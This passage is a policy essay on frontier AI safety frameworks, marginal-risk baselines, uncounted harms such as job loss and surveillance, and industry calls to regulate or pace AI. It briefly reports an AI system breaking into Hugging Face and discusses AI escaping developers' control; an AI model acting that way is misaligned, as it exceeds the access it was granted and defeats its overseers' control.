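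Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. This discretion let Anthropic act before anything had gone wrong, when a rule tied to test results might not have required it to. But outsiders cannot predict when a company will use its discretion, and if it never does, they cannot object that it has broken a promise. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that if the company stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would change that belief.

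### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon said little more than that they consider what a model adds to tools people can already use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta went further, in quite different ways.

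In April 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. It lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if the company has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released or developed a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The reduction is allowed only if it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The section is therefore more restrictive than Fortune's summary, which said that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI says the company's leaders make the decision.

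In August 2026 OpenAI held back an upcoming model, Astra, for reasons unrelated to this clause. Its tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some of the work and delayed Astra's wider release, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the new precautions to Astra's abilities and to a separate incident in which the company's AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

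*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's precautions included pausing one kind of training for about two weeks and putting its largest training run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level and required stronger safeguards for its release. The public was using Astra by October. So the framework did lead OpenAI to conclude "not yet", and the company accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The competitor clause may be revised or dropped, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

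Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it replaced that sentence with a milder version. It wrote that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that it might lower its security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is a claim about how well safeguards work, and for security it is often right, because protecting a model from theft achieves little if the thieves can download an equally capable one.

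Meta's February 2025 framework makes the comparison part of the threshold itself. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta's model and a rival's could each enable the same attack. Taken literally, the definition counts neither model as critical, because the attack could still occur using the other, even though it could not occur without at least one of them. Parfit's two shooters could excuse themselves in the same way. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, so its staff may interpret it more sensibly.

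Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. A developer that weakens a safeguard because a rival did might face a similar claim, and its earlier adoption of the safeguard would show that it knew about the danger.

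### Choosing a baseline

All these clauses rely on marginal risk, which means little without a specified baseline. A company can compare its new model with what people could do without AI, the models available at some past date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen's 2025 workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* is about this choice, particularly the difference between pre-AI and post-AI baselines.

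A company can compare what an attacker could do with its model to what the attacker could do with textbooks and a search engine (a pre-AI baseline) or with the AI models already available (a post-AI baseline). A model that gives excellent help with a biological weapon might add a great deal of risk by the first measure and almost none by the second. Both answers can be correct. The first is useful to a government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become, and the second to someone who wants to know what one more release would change.

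Companies have good reason to use some kind of comparison. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can say with confidence that a model has, for example, a 0.3 per cent chance of causing one. It is easier to find out whether a new model gives better instructions than an old one. Other industries use marginal risk too. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. But lowering safeguards because a rival's are worse is a different use of comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor with more fatalities.

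### How small increases add up

A moving baseline can let risk grow without any release breaking the rules. Suppose a company will not release a model that increases risk by more than 15 per cent, and that each of its models is in fact 10 per cent riskier than the one before. If the original model's risk is 100, the releases look like this:

| Release | Risk | Increase over previous release | Increase over original |
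|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If the company compares each release only with its predecessor, every one passes, although the second would already fail a comparison with the original. By the tenth release, the risk is 2.6 times its original level, even though no single approved increase exceeded 10 per cent. To keep the risk within 15 per cent of the original over ten releases, the company would have to limit each increase to about 1.4 per cent.

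Two companies can produce the same result by taking turns to release a model 10 per cent riskier than the other's latest, since each can truthfully say it stayed close to what was already on the market. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation of risk a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". OpenAI's clause offers some protection, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival cannot keep releasing riskier models than that rival does. But it can still weaken its safeguards each time the least careful developer does, so that developer sets the standard.

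The percentages are invented, and nobody could measure them this precisely. That makes drift harder to notice, because the tests are too imprecise to detect an increase of 10 per cent. A fixed baseline also has a drawback. A new model might look alarming compared with the models of 2023 even if it does nothing that a free download cannot do, and withholding it would then deprive users of its benefits without making anyone safer. Anthropic's policy of reporting absolute risk alongside marginal risk is a sensible response because it lets readers see the total grow, but it does not specify a total at which the company must stop.

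### When one company's restraint reduces the risk

The companies' defence is strongest for deliberate misuse. If everyone who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon knows that a rival's model will help them, and can easily use it, then one company's safeguards stop none of them. Similarly, one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already have it.

The defence fails if some of the ten have never heard of the rival's model, lack the skill to run it, or could do more with two unprotected models than with one. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would always know about the riskiest model and be able to switch to it, and think it unlikely that attackers would gain nothing from combining two. A company would also have to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, with incomplete information and a financial interest in finding them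 weak. Anthropic could hardly be sure about a competitor's model, since it released its own Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without having settled whether that model had crossed a threshold.

Comparison with a rival is much less relevant for accidents. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one in every 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 100 people. A company with 40 million users then lowers its safeguards to the same standard. Another 400 people get harmful advice, and the 100 people the rival harmed are no better off. A company that keeps its stronger safeguards protects its own users whatever its rivals do, unless those users switch to a rival.

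Similarly, the risk of AI escaping its developers' control grows with the number of models. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent with two models and about 9.6 per cent with ten, assuming the risks are independent. They may not be, and Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems could interact unpredictably and make one another worse.

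A company in the lead also has more influence than one that is catching up. If it is the first to build a model with a dangerous ability, holding that model back delays the danger for everyone until somebody else builds a similar one. A delay of a few months might give software makers time to fix many of the flaws that a model like Astra could find. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its promise to delay when it has a clear lead.

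Its larger claim, that a responsible developer that stops will lose the ability to improve the industry, depends on how developers influence one another. Amodei calls the good kind of influence a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This evidence comes from an interested party, but other developers did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published one.

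If rivals copy Anthropic, though, the risks they pose are partly avoidable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A defender could reply that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice and help with recruitment, but would not copy a halt that required a large sacrifice. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for staying at the frontier, because the influence Anthropic preserves by staying there would then extend only to practices that require little sacrifice.

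In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that competitors respond to Anthropic's speed as well as its standards, so Anthropic makes the whole race faster. Amodei agrees that being ahead accelerates the field, and concedes that a company can also influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. A developer that slowed down would therefore keep some of its influence, and its critics and defenders mainly need to find out how much it would lose.

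Amodei calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" is an inevitability claim. He supports "undesirable" by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Even if he is right about both, Anthropic could still stop by itself.

The delays of 2026 offer some evidence about how stopping affects a company commercially. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause. OpenAI remained among the leading developers after holding Astra back. But investors may have been reacting to other things, and both companies may have expected to resume within weeks or months. We can therefore infer little about a halt lasting years, which the strongest safeguards might require if nobody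 yet knows how to build them.

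## Which harms are counted and which are left out

A company's promise to halt a model applies only to the dangers listed in its framework. OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, which the company's Preparedness Framework covers. If tests had instead suggested that Astra would put half the world's translators out of work, the framework would not have required a delay. A framework can therefore include a real power to refuse without letting anyone use it against most of what people dislike about AI.

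Anyone who assumes that deployment is settled has a reason to keep the list short:

1. Somebody will deploy the system, so the only choice left is between versions of it.
2. A harm matters to that choice only if some versions cause more of it than others.
3. A harm that every version causes equally gives no reason to prefer any of them.
4. So a list meant to guide the choice can leave that harm out.

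This reasoning is sound if line 1 is true. Someone choosing between two cars can ignore parking costs that are the same for both, but not if they could also take the train.

Suppose a vendor has an old and a new version of its hiring software. Both do 50 units of good by saving recruiters time, and both do 60 units of harm by shutting low scorers out of a whole trade. The old version does another 40 units of harm by misjudging applicants, mostly women, while the new version does only another 10 this way.

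| Option | Benefit | Harm from mistakes | Harm from exclusion | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 40 | 60 | −50 |
| New version | 50 | 10 | 60 | −20 |
| No software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new version is 30 units better than the old one whatever figure goes in the exclusion column. But whether the vendor should sell either version depends on that figure. If the vendor leaves it out, the new version seems to do 40 units more good than harm.

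The mistakes about women are *harm from defects*, which better engineering could remove. The exclusion is *harm from working as intended*, which remains when the system performs correctly. A framework that assumes deployment is inevitable still counts some harm from working as intended. For example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is doing what its user asked, but its developer can add a filter. Because that harm differs between versions of the model, the framework counts it. The framework leaves out harm that no safeguard can reduce without defeating the product's purpose.

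Amodei's November 2026 essay contains a mild example. He writes, in explaining why he went into AI, that it was wrong to treat the risks as fixed and ask if the benefits were worth them. People could change the size of the risks, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". His examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which all depend partly on a developer's safeguards. He keeps "whether" in the question and counts a developer's willingness to hold a model back among the things that matter. But his argument works only for risks that depend on how people build AI. Building a model more carefully would not help translators if it replaced them because it translates well.

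### Facial recognition that works

In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Microsoft responded to these errors with a system that performed better across skin tones. Nabil Hassein asked who would benefit from reliably identifying Black people, a question that applies even to a system without these errors. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, whom Greene and colleagues quote, raised a similar concern when she warned against "confusing 'inclusion' in more 'diverse' surveillance systems with justice and equality".

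An objection to errors and an objection to surveillance pick out different harms:

| Harm | Objection to errors | Objection to surveillance | Effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police question the wrong person after a false match | Yes | Yes | Reduces it |
| A phone fails to recognise its darker-skinned owner | Yes | No | Reduces it |
| Police identify people at a lawful protest | No | Yes | Increases it |
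| People stay away from meetings because they expect police to identify them | No | Yes | Probably increases it |
| Cameras record Black neighbourhoods more than others | No | Yes | Leaves it unchanged |

Suppose police photograph a peaceful protest by 500 Black and 500 white people and try to name everyone in the pictures. Their software correctly names 90 per cent of the white protesters but only 65 per cent of the Black protesters. An upgrade raises the figure for Black protesters to 90 per cent. Mistakes fall from 225 to 100, and the gap between the groups disappears. The police can also name 125 more protesters, all of them Black.

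Whether the upgrade is an improvement depends on the consequences of errors and correct matches. Reducing errors does good if an error would send officers to a stranger's door and a correct match would go into a file that nobody reads. But it does only harm if the system's errors leave protesters unnamed and a correct match leads to someone losing a job. An audit of error rates would give the same favourable result in both cases.

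Hassein and Nelson can accept all this and still want fewer false matches, since mistakenly arresting an innocent person does serious harm. Accurate identification also does good when the police are looking for a kidnapper. Accuracy alone therefore can't settle whether the police should use the software, and somebody has to judge what they use it for. Some companies later stopped selling facial recognition to the police, but a company that stopped only because of unequal error rates would have good reason to resume sales once the rates were equal.

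### What the counts of guidelines can show

If guideline writers prefer to address harms that engineers can fix, the topics they cover should reflect that. In the best-known count, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (Cole, Cant and colleagues, 2022) reports that only five of these appeared in most of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Sustainability, the principle closest to environmental harm, ranked next to last, and solidarity ranked last.

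None of the eleven principles is named after labour, surveillance or the concentration of power. The 84 documents may still discuss these subjects, because someone sorting passages by principle could put surveillance under privacy and lost jobs under justice or solidarity. The survey counted values, and one value can cover both harm from defects and harm from systems that work as intended. A passage on privacy, for example, may be about a hospital that leaks its records or an employer that reads its staff's messages as planned. To find out how often guidelines mention the second kind of harm, researchers would have to check whether the harm in each passage would remain if the system worked perfectly.

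Cole and colleagues looked at how often research on AI ethics discusses work. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "AI ethics" and got 2,922 results. Adding "work" to the search left 1,321, of which 309 were in the social sciences. Only 58 of those 309, or 19 per cent, discussed AI ethics in relation to work and employment. The 58 are 2 per cent of the original results, but the share of the field that is about work may be higher, because the count leaves out papers in areas such as law, management and computer science. The search covered research papers, not guidelines, so it is at best indirect evidence about what guidelines omit.

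Their comparison covers only four official sets of principles but is more revealing. A US executive order on AI in federal agencies did not discuss work specifically, and the European Parliament's guidelines noted a concern about the labour market. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, said much more. Both addressed labour rights and asked governments to help workers learn new skills. UNESCO wanted a "fair transition" for employees at risk.

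The OECD and UNESCO counted harm to workers, but their main remedy was for workers to adapt. Retraining a translator makes sense only if the software that took the work is going to stay. UNESCO also asked governments to assess AI's effects on labour rights, and a government could in principle abandon a system because of such an assessment. Still, a critic who searched these documents only for missing topics would overlook how the inevitability assumption affects the remedies.

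### How safety frameworks define severe harm

Frontier safety frameworks have explicit rules for which harms they count. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of these, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has no such rule for other harms, however large.

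OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses much lower figures. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives no figures and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the industry's shared approach by describing the practice of members including OpenAI and Anthropic.

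| Document | What counts as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
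| Frontier Model Forum's report | Severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars |

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is sensible for a specialised procedure, but a threshold measured in deaths, injuries and dollars also excludes some harms whatever their scale. A government that used AI to identify every one of its critics could end political freedom in a country without killing thousands of people or damaging its economy. Anthropic's wording is broader and might cover this case. Anthropic is also concerned that AI could speed up research enough to cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", which is one form of concentrated power.

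Size is only one condition. OpenAI tracks a danger if it passes five tests:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a way for AI to cause the harm.
- *Measurable*: tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for harm.
- *Severe*: the harm meets the definition in the table.
- *Net new*: people could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

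The Frontier Model Forum has four similar tests: added risk, severity and scale, a credible pathway to harm, and speed or irreversibility. It has no separate test of measurability.

These criteria would probably exclude most of the harms that critics of AI deployment raise. The harm from accurate hiring scores that shut people out of a trade isn't severe in OpenAI's sense, because nobody dies and the losses are spread over many people. Widespread job losses could cost enough to count as severe, but they would probably develop over years, and governments could compensate the workers. Police use of AI to identify protesters may well be a net new harm, since no police force could afford enough officers to do it by hand, but it isn't severe in OpenAI's sense either. A small group that used AI to take over a government might do irreparable damage, but testing a model can't show who will control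 it.

There is a good reason to require that harm be sudden or irreversible. A company can notice and correct a slow harm after release, but a company that waited for evidence of an engineered epidemic would act too late. The Forum says the risks it has in mind typically come without adequate warning. But Collingridge's problem shows that a slow harm can become hard to correct even if it is never an emergency.

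### Harm spread over many incidents or many firms

Suppose a chatbot's medical advice contributes to two deaths a week, each in a different town. After a year, 104 people have died, but no incident has killed more than one or two. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths from a single incident would not cover them. That figure is only one part of a broader definition, so OpenAI could still decide that the deaths were severe. But someone would first have to add them up, which wouldn't happen if reviewers examined one incident at a time.

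The same definition works better for harm that several firms share. The test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the deaths, so if three companies' models all helped with one attack that killed 60 people, each company would have to count all 60. OpenAI's net-new test has a similar advantage, because its baseline is the world without frontier AI rather than the models of rivals. The companies have more trouble with harm that is both shared and scattered. If five vendors' scores each shut an applicant out of a different fifth of the jobs in a trade, she can't work in that trade, even though no single vendor has shut her out of all of it.

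Anthropic argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", meaning the total risk from all developers. This argument also supports longer lists of harms, because a harm to which each company contributes a little would otherwise appear on nobody's list.

The definition of harm could soon matter outside the companies. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft proposal for Congress, obtained by Politico, that would let the authorities block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high bar for banning a product is reasonable, since a ban also harms the people who would have used it. But if Congress adopted that bar and no other law filled the gap, a model whose many small harms added up to enormous harm would stay on the market.

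### Other documents, hard measurements and lost benefits

Companies reply that their safety frameworks were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it said it would address it through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In June 2026, OpenAI published a policy agenda with sections on deepfakes, energy, and "workforce and economic transition".

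This is a fair answer to the accusation that the companies ignore these harms, but a weaker answer to the question of where a company could decide against a product because of them. A company can use its rules for customers to refuse a particular use, such as political lobbying, but those rules can't deal with harm from the uses it permits and advertises. The company's researchers can establish that translators are losing work, but they can only publish that finding unless the company has decided in advance how to respond.

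Another reply is that nobody can measure some harms before release. A laboratory can test whether a model gives good advice on growing a virus, whereas the harm done by surveillance depends on who buys the software, where they put the cameras and what the law allows. But the Frontier Model Forum admits that estimates of even the most extreme risks are mostly qualitative and that developers have limited evidence about how such harms would happen. It includes these risks anyway because of what is at stake. Since companies accept rough judgments about catastrophes, they could also make them about surveillance or work.

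Anthropic and OpenAI already measure something close to the effect on work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether its models could replace its research staff. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement compares a model's effect to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies measure this because AI research might advance faster than their safety precautions, and neither threshold counts engineers' job losses as a harm. Testing models on the work of translators or accountants in the same way would provide some evidence about the effect on those jobs before release, though it would not predict unemployment, which also depends on demand and on what else people can do.

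The best reply is that someone who assumes deployment will happen can overlook the good that would be lost without it, as well as the harm. In the example of the two versions of hiring software, both versions do 50 units of good, so the benefit, like exclusion, doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the benefit were 100, the new version would do 30 units more good than harm even with exclusion included, and withholding it would be a mistake. A vendor that counted exclusion but not the time recruiters save would be biased towards refusal.

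Companies rarely leave out the benefits. The OpenAI framework opens by referring to systems that "create significant benefits", and Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But the risks in those reports are catastrophic ones. If Anthropic compares all of a model's benefits with only its catastrophic risks, the model will look better than it is.

### Whether inevitability explains the omissions

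We would expect omissions like these if authors assumed that deployment was inevitable, but also if they preferred harms they could measure. Error rates are easy to measure, and Greene and colleagues noticed that the statements they studied treated ethical problems as things that experts can measure objectively. The facial recognition dispute fits both explanations, so it can't help us choose between them.

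In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers from the harms it tracks to a lower category of harms it is still researching. It explained that the necessary information is classified, that anyone building a bomb would face physical obstacles such as getting the material, and that outsiders can't fully study the problem. Nuclear terrorism is a serious harm, and engineers don't regard it as an acceptable side effect of a useful product. A company can therefore apparently give a harm lower priority because it is hard to measure, even when claims that deployment is inevitable play no part.

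OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion seems to have a different cause. Its list of precautions showed that it could do something about persuasion, so the assumption of inevitability gave it no reason to drop the subject. The company said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This resembles a claim of futility, because it emphasises how little one company can do. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's document for regulators included "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of systemic risk. Nothing suggests that manipulation had become easier to measure, and OpenAI still called its approach exploratory and preferred monitoring after release to testing before it. The change most likely came about because OpenAI wrote the new document to comply with the law.

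OpenAI's list of dangers includes manipulation, but the company defined no risk levels for it. It defined three levels each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI's general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without levels, it is hard to see what result would make the risk of manipulation unacceptable. A law can therefore put a harm on a company's list without giving the company a usable reason to refuse to deploy a model.

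Concern about legal liability may also shorten the lists of harms. If a vendor writes down that its accurate scores will shut people out of a trade, those people's lawyers could use the document against it. This motive is plausible, but companies are unlikely to admit to it, and the frameworks offer no direct evidence of it.

Cole and colleagues instead blame political assumptions for the neglect of working conditions. They argue that most writers on AI ethics take private ownership and existing economic relations for granted, and think of people as citizens and consumers with individual rights, seldom as workers. On this view, guidelines would still overlook working conditions even if their writers were willing to reject a system, because they would reject it over privacy. The assumption of inevitability may then have less effect on which people the writers consider than on what they propose,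 such as retraining workers.

The early safety frameworks are the clearest evidence that the assumption of inevitability doesn't fully explain which harms are left out. In them, companies promised to hold a model back, so they did not treat deployment as settled, yet they left out labour, surveillance and most other harms from systems working as intended. If the assumption alone had kept those harms off the list, they should have reappeared once companies accepted that they might not deploy. Leaving them out may even have made the promise to halt possible. A company can promise to halt over new biological weapons because it expects to face that choice rarely, if ever. But a promise to halt over lost jobs might apply to products it already sells, and a company that had to make both promises together might have made neither.

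## Passing the decision to governments

A company that will not promise to halt by itself can still ask a government to make everyone halt. In 2026 several leading AI developers moved some way towards this, and their inevitability claim changed from "nobody can stop this" to "we cannot stop alone".

A law against deploying AI would be pointless if nobody could stop deployment, but it may be what companies need if they merely cannot stop alone, like the five firms that could avert all their harm only by abstaining together. Saying "we cannot stop alone" also removes the question of whether to deploy from company ethics. Employees can leave that question to Congress and go back to making the product safer. Anthropic's safety policy now makes a similar separation between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

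But a company still has to decide whether to support such a law and what to do until it exists. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed the technology, which left the final decision to Congress. A company that says it cannot stop alone may instead carry on while it waits for a law.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". "Afford" refers to the cost of stopping, but a company can have a duty to do something expensive.

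Antitrust law gives developers a better reason to involve the state. If competitors agree to pause, a regulator may treat the agreement as a cartel restricting output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, and proposes new laws and official guidance to reassure them. Companies might therefore need permission to stop together, but each can stop by itself without it.

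### What the industry has been willing to accept

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, a former AI researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept that technology companies used ethics to avoid regulation. Ochigame distinguished three possibilities: no legal regulation, with ethics left voluntary; moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments but hardly affects profits; and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. Ochigame wrote that the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third. For example, while San Francisco and other cities were banning their own agencies from using facial recognition, Microsoft lobbied for a milder Washington State law that required tests for bias.

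The lobbying record of the next few years mostly fits. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that the AI Act should not class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, according to documents obtained by TIME. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the bill's provisions letting the state act before harm occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

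By 2026 the companies had divided over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a rival group that opposes strict state laws. Some executives wanted legislation for a less principled reason. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown on AI worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Predictable rules can be good for business, so this change of mind is compatible with Ochigame's claim.

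Anthropic's proposals are harder to reconcile with the claim that companies support only moderate regulation. The company now wants the government to be able to block a model, which would prevent the company from earning money from it. Calling any law that a company supports "moderate" would save the claim only by making it impossible to disprove. A fairer test is whether a company still supports such a law when a regulator uses it against a product the company is about to sell.

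### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. Because companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

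The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the letter. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) followed with a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and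 Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* that Demis Hassabis had also backed the call.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. He also argued that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

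In the essay, Amodei calls for a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, the company therefore accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to follow.

Others have asked for outright prohibitions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban it and create a cabinet department to police the industry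 (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plans for a bill with criminal penalties.

| Proposal | What the government would stop | When it could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Release of a model that could cause mass harm through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control | Unless a federal judge blocks it |
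| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Release, training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risk | Unless the government blocks it |
| Khanna's bill | AI that improves itself | Once federal safeguards exist |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Once there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
| Sanders's bill | Development of superintelligence | Never |

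All five could lead to non-deployment, but their defaults differ. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's draft would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report a dangerous finding, and the Commerce Department would then have to present the evidence to a judge. If the evidence were ambiguous, the company could presumably release the model, whereas the Statement would keep the prohibition in place. This difference could often matter, since Anthropic's own tests for biological danger have given ambiguous results.

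Amodei opposes a general pause mainly because people would lose AI's benefits and authoritarian states might get ahead. In his September essay, he adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying alignment in models that weak would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models worth studying and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

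That last point supports a longer halt as well as a slower pace. Amodei prefers a slower pace to a halt mainly because of China, but he also argues that the United States can hold China back with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and better security. If he is right, American developers could stop for roughly as long as their lead lasts without letting China overtake them. His argument therefore limits how long a pause can last, but it justifies rejecting a pause altogether only if the lead is very short or the lost benefits are very large.

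### The charge of regulatory capture

According to the same Axios report, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to serve its own interests. He had made related charges in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to AI's dangers, was "orchestrated".

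A person can worry about this without sharing Sacks's politics. Ochigame observed that large firms may prefer mild regulation to none because they can pay for compliance staff more easily than smaller firms can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A general slowdown can benefit the company in the lead, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for one.

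Some details of the plan count against this charge. A company trying to escape stricter rules would want a federal law that overrode state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain "free to go further in most areas", as Lotz reports, and says complying with the new law should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions. But the October draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would have protected developers from the kind of crackdown executives disliked. A proposal can benefit its author and still be good policy, so legislators have to judge each provision separately.

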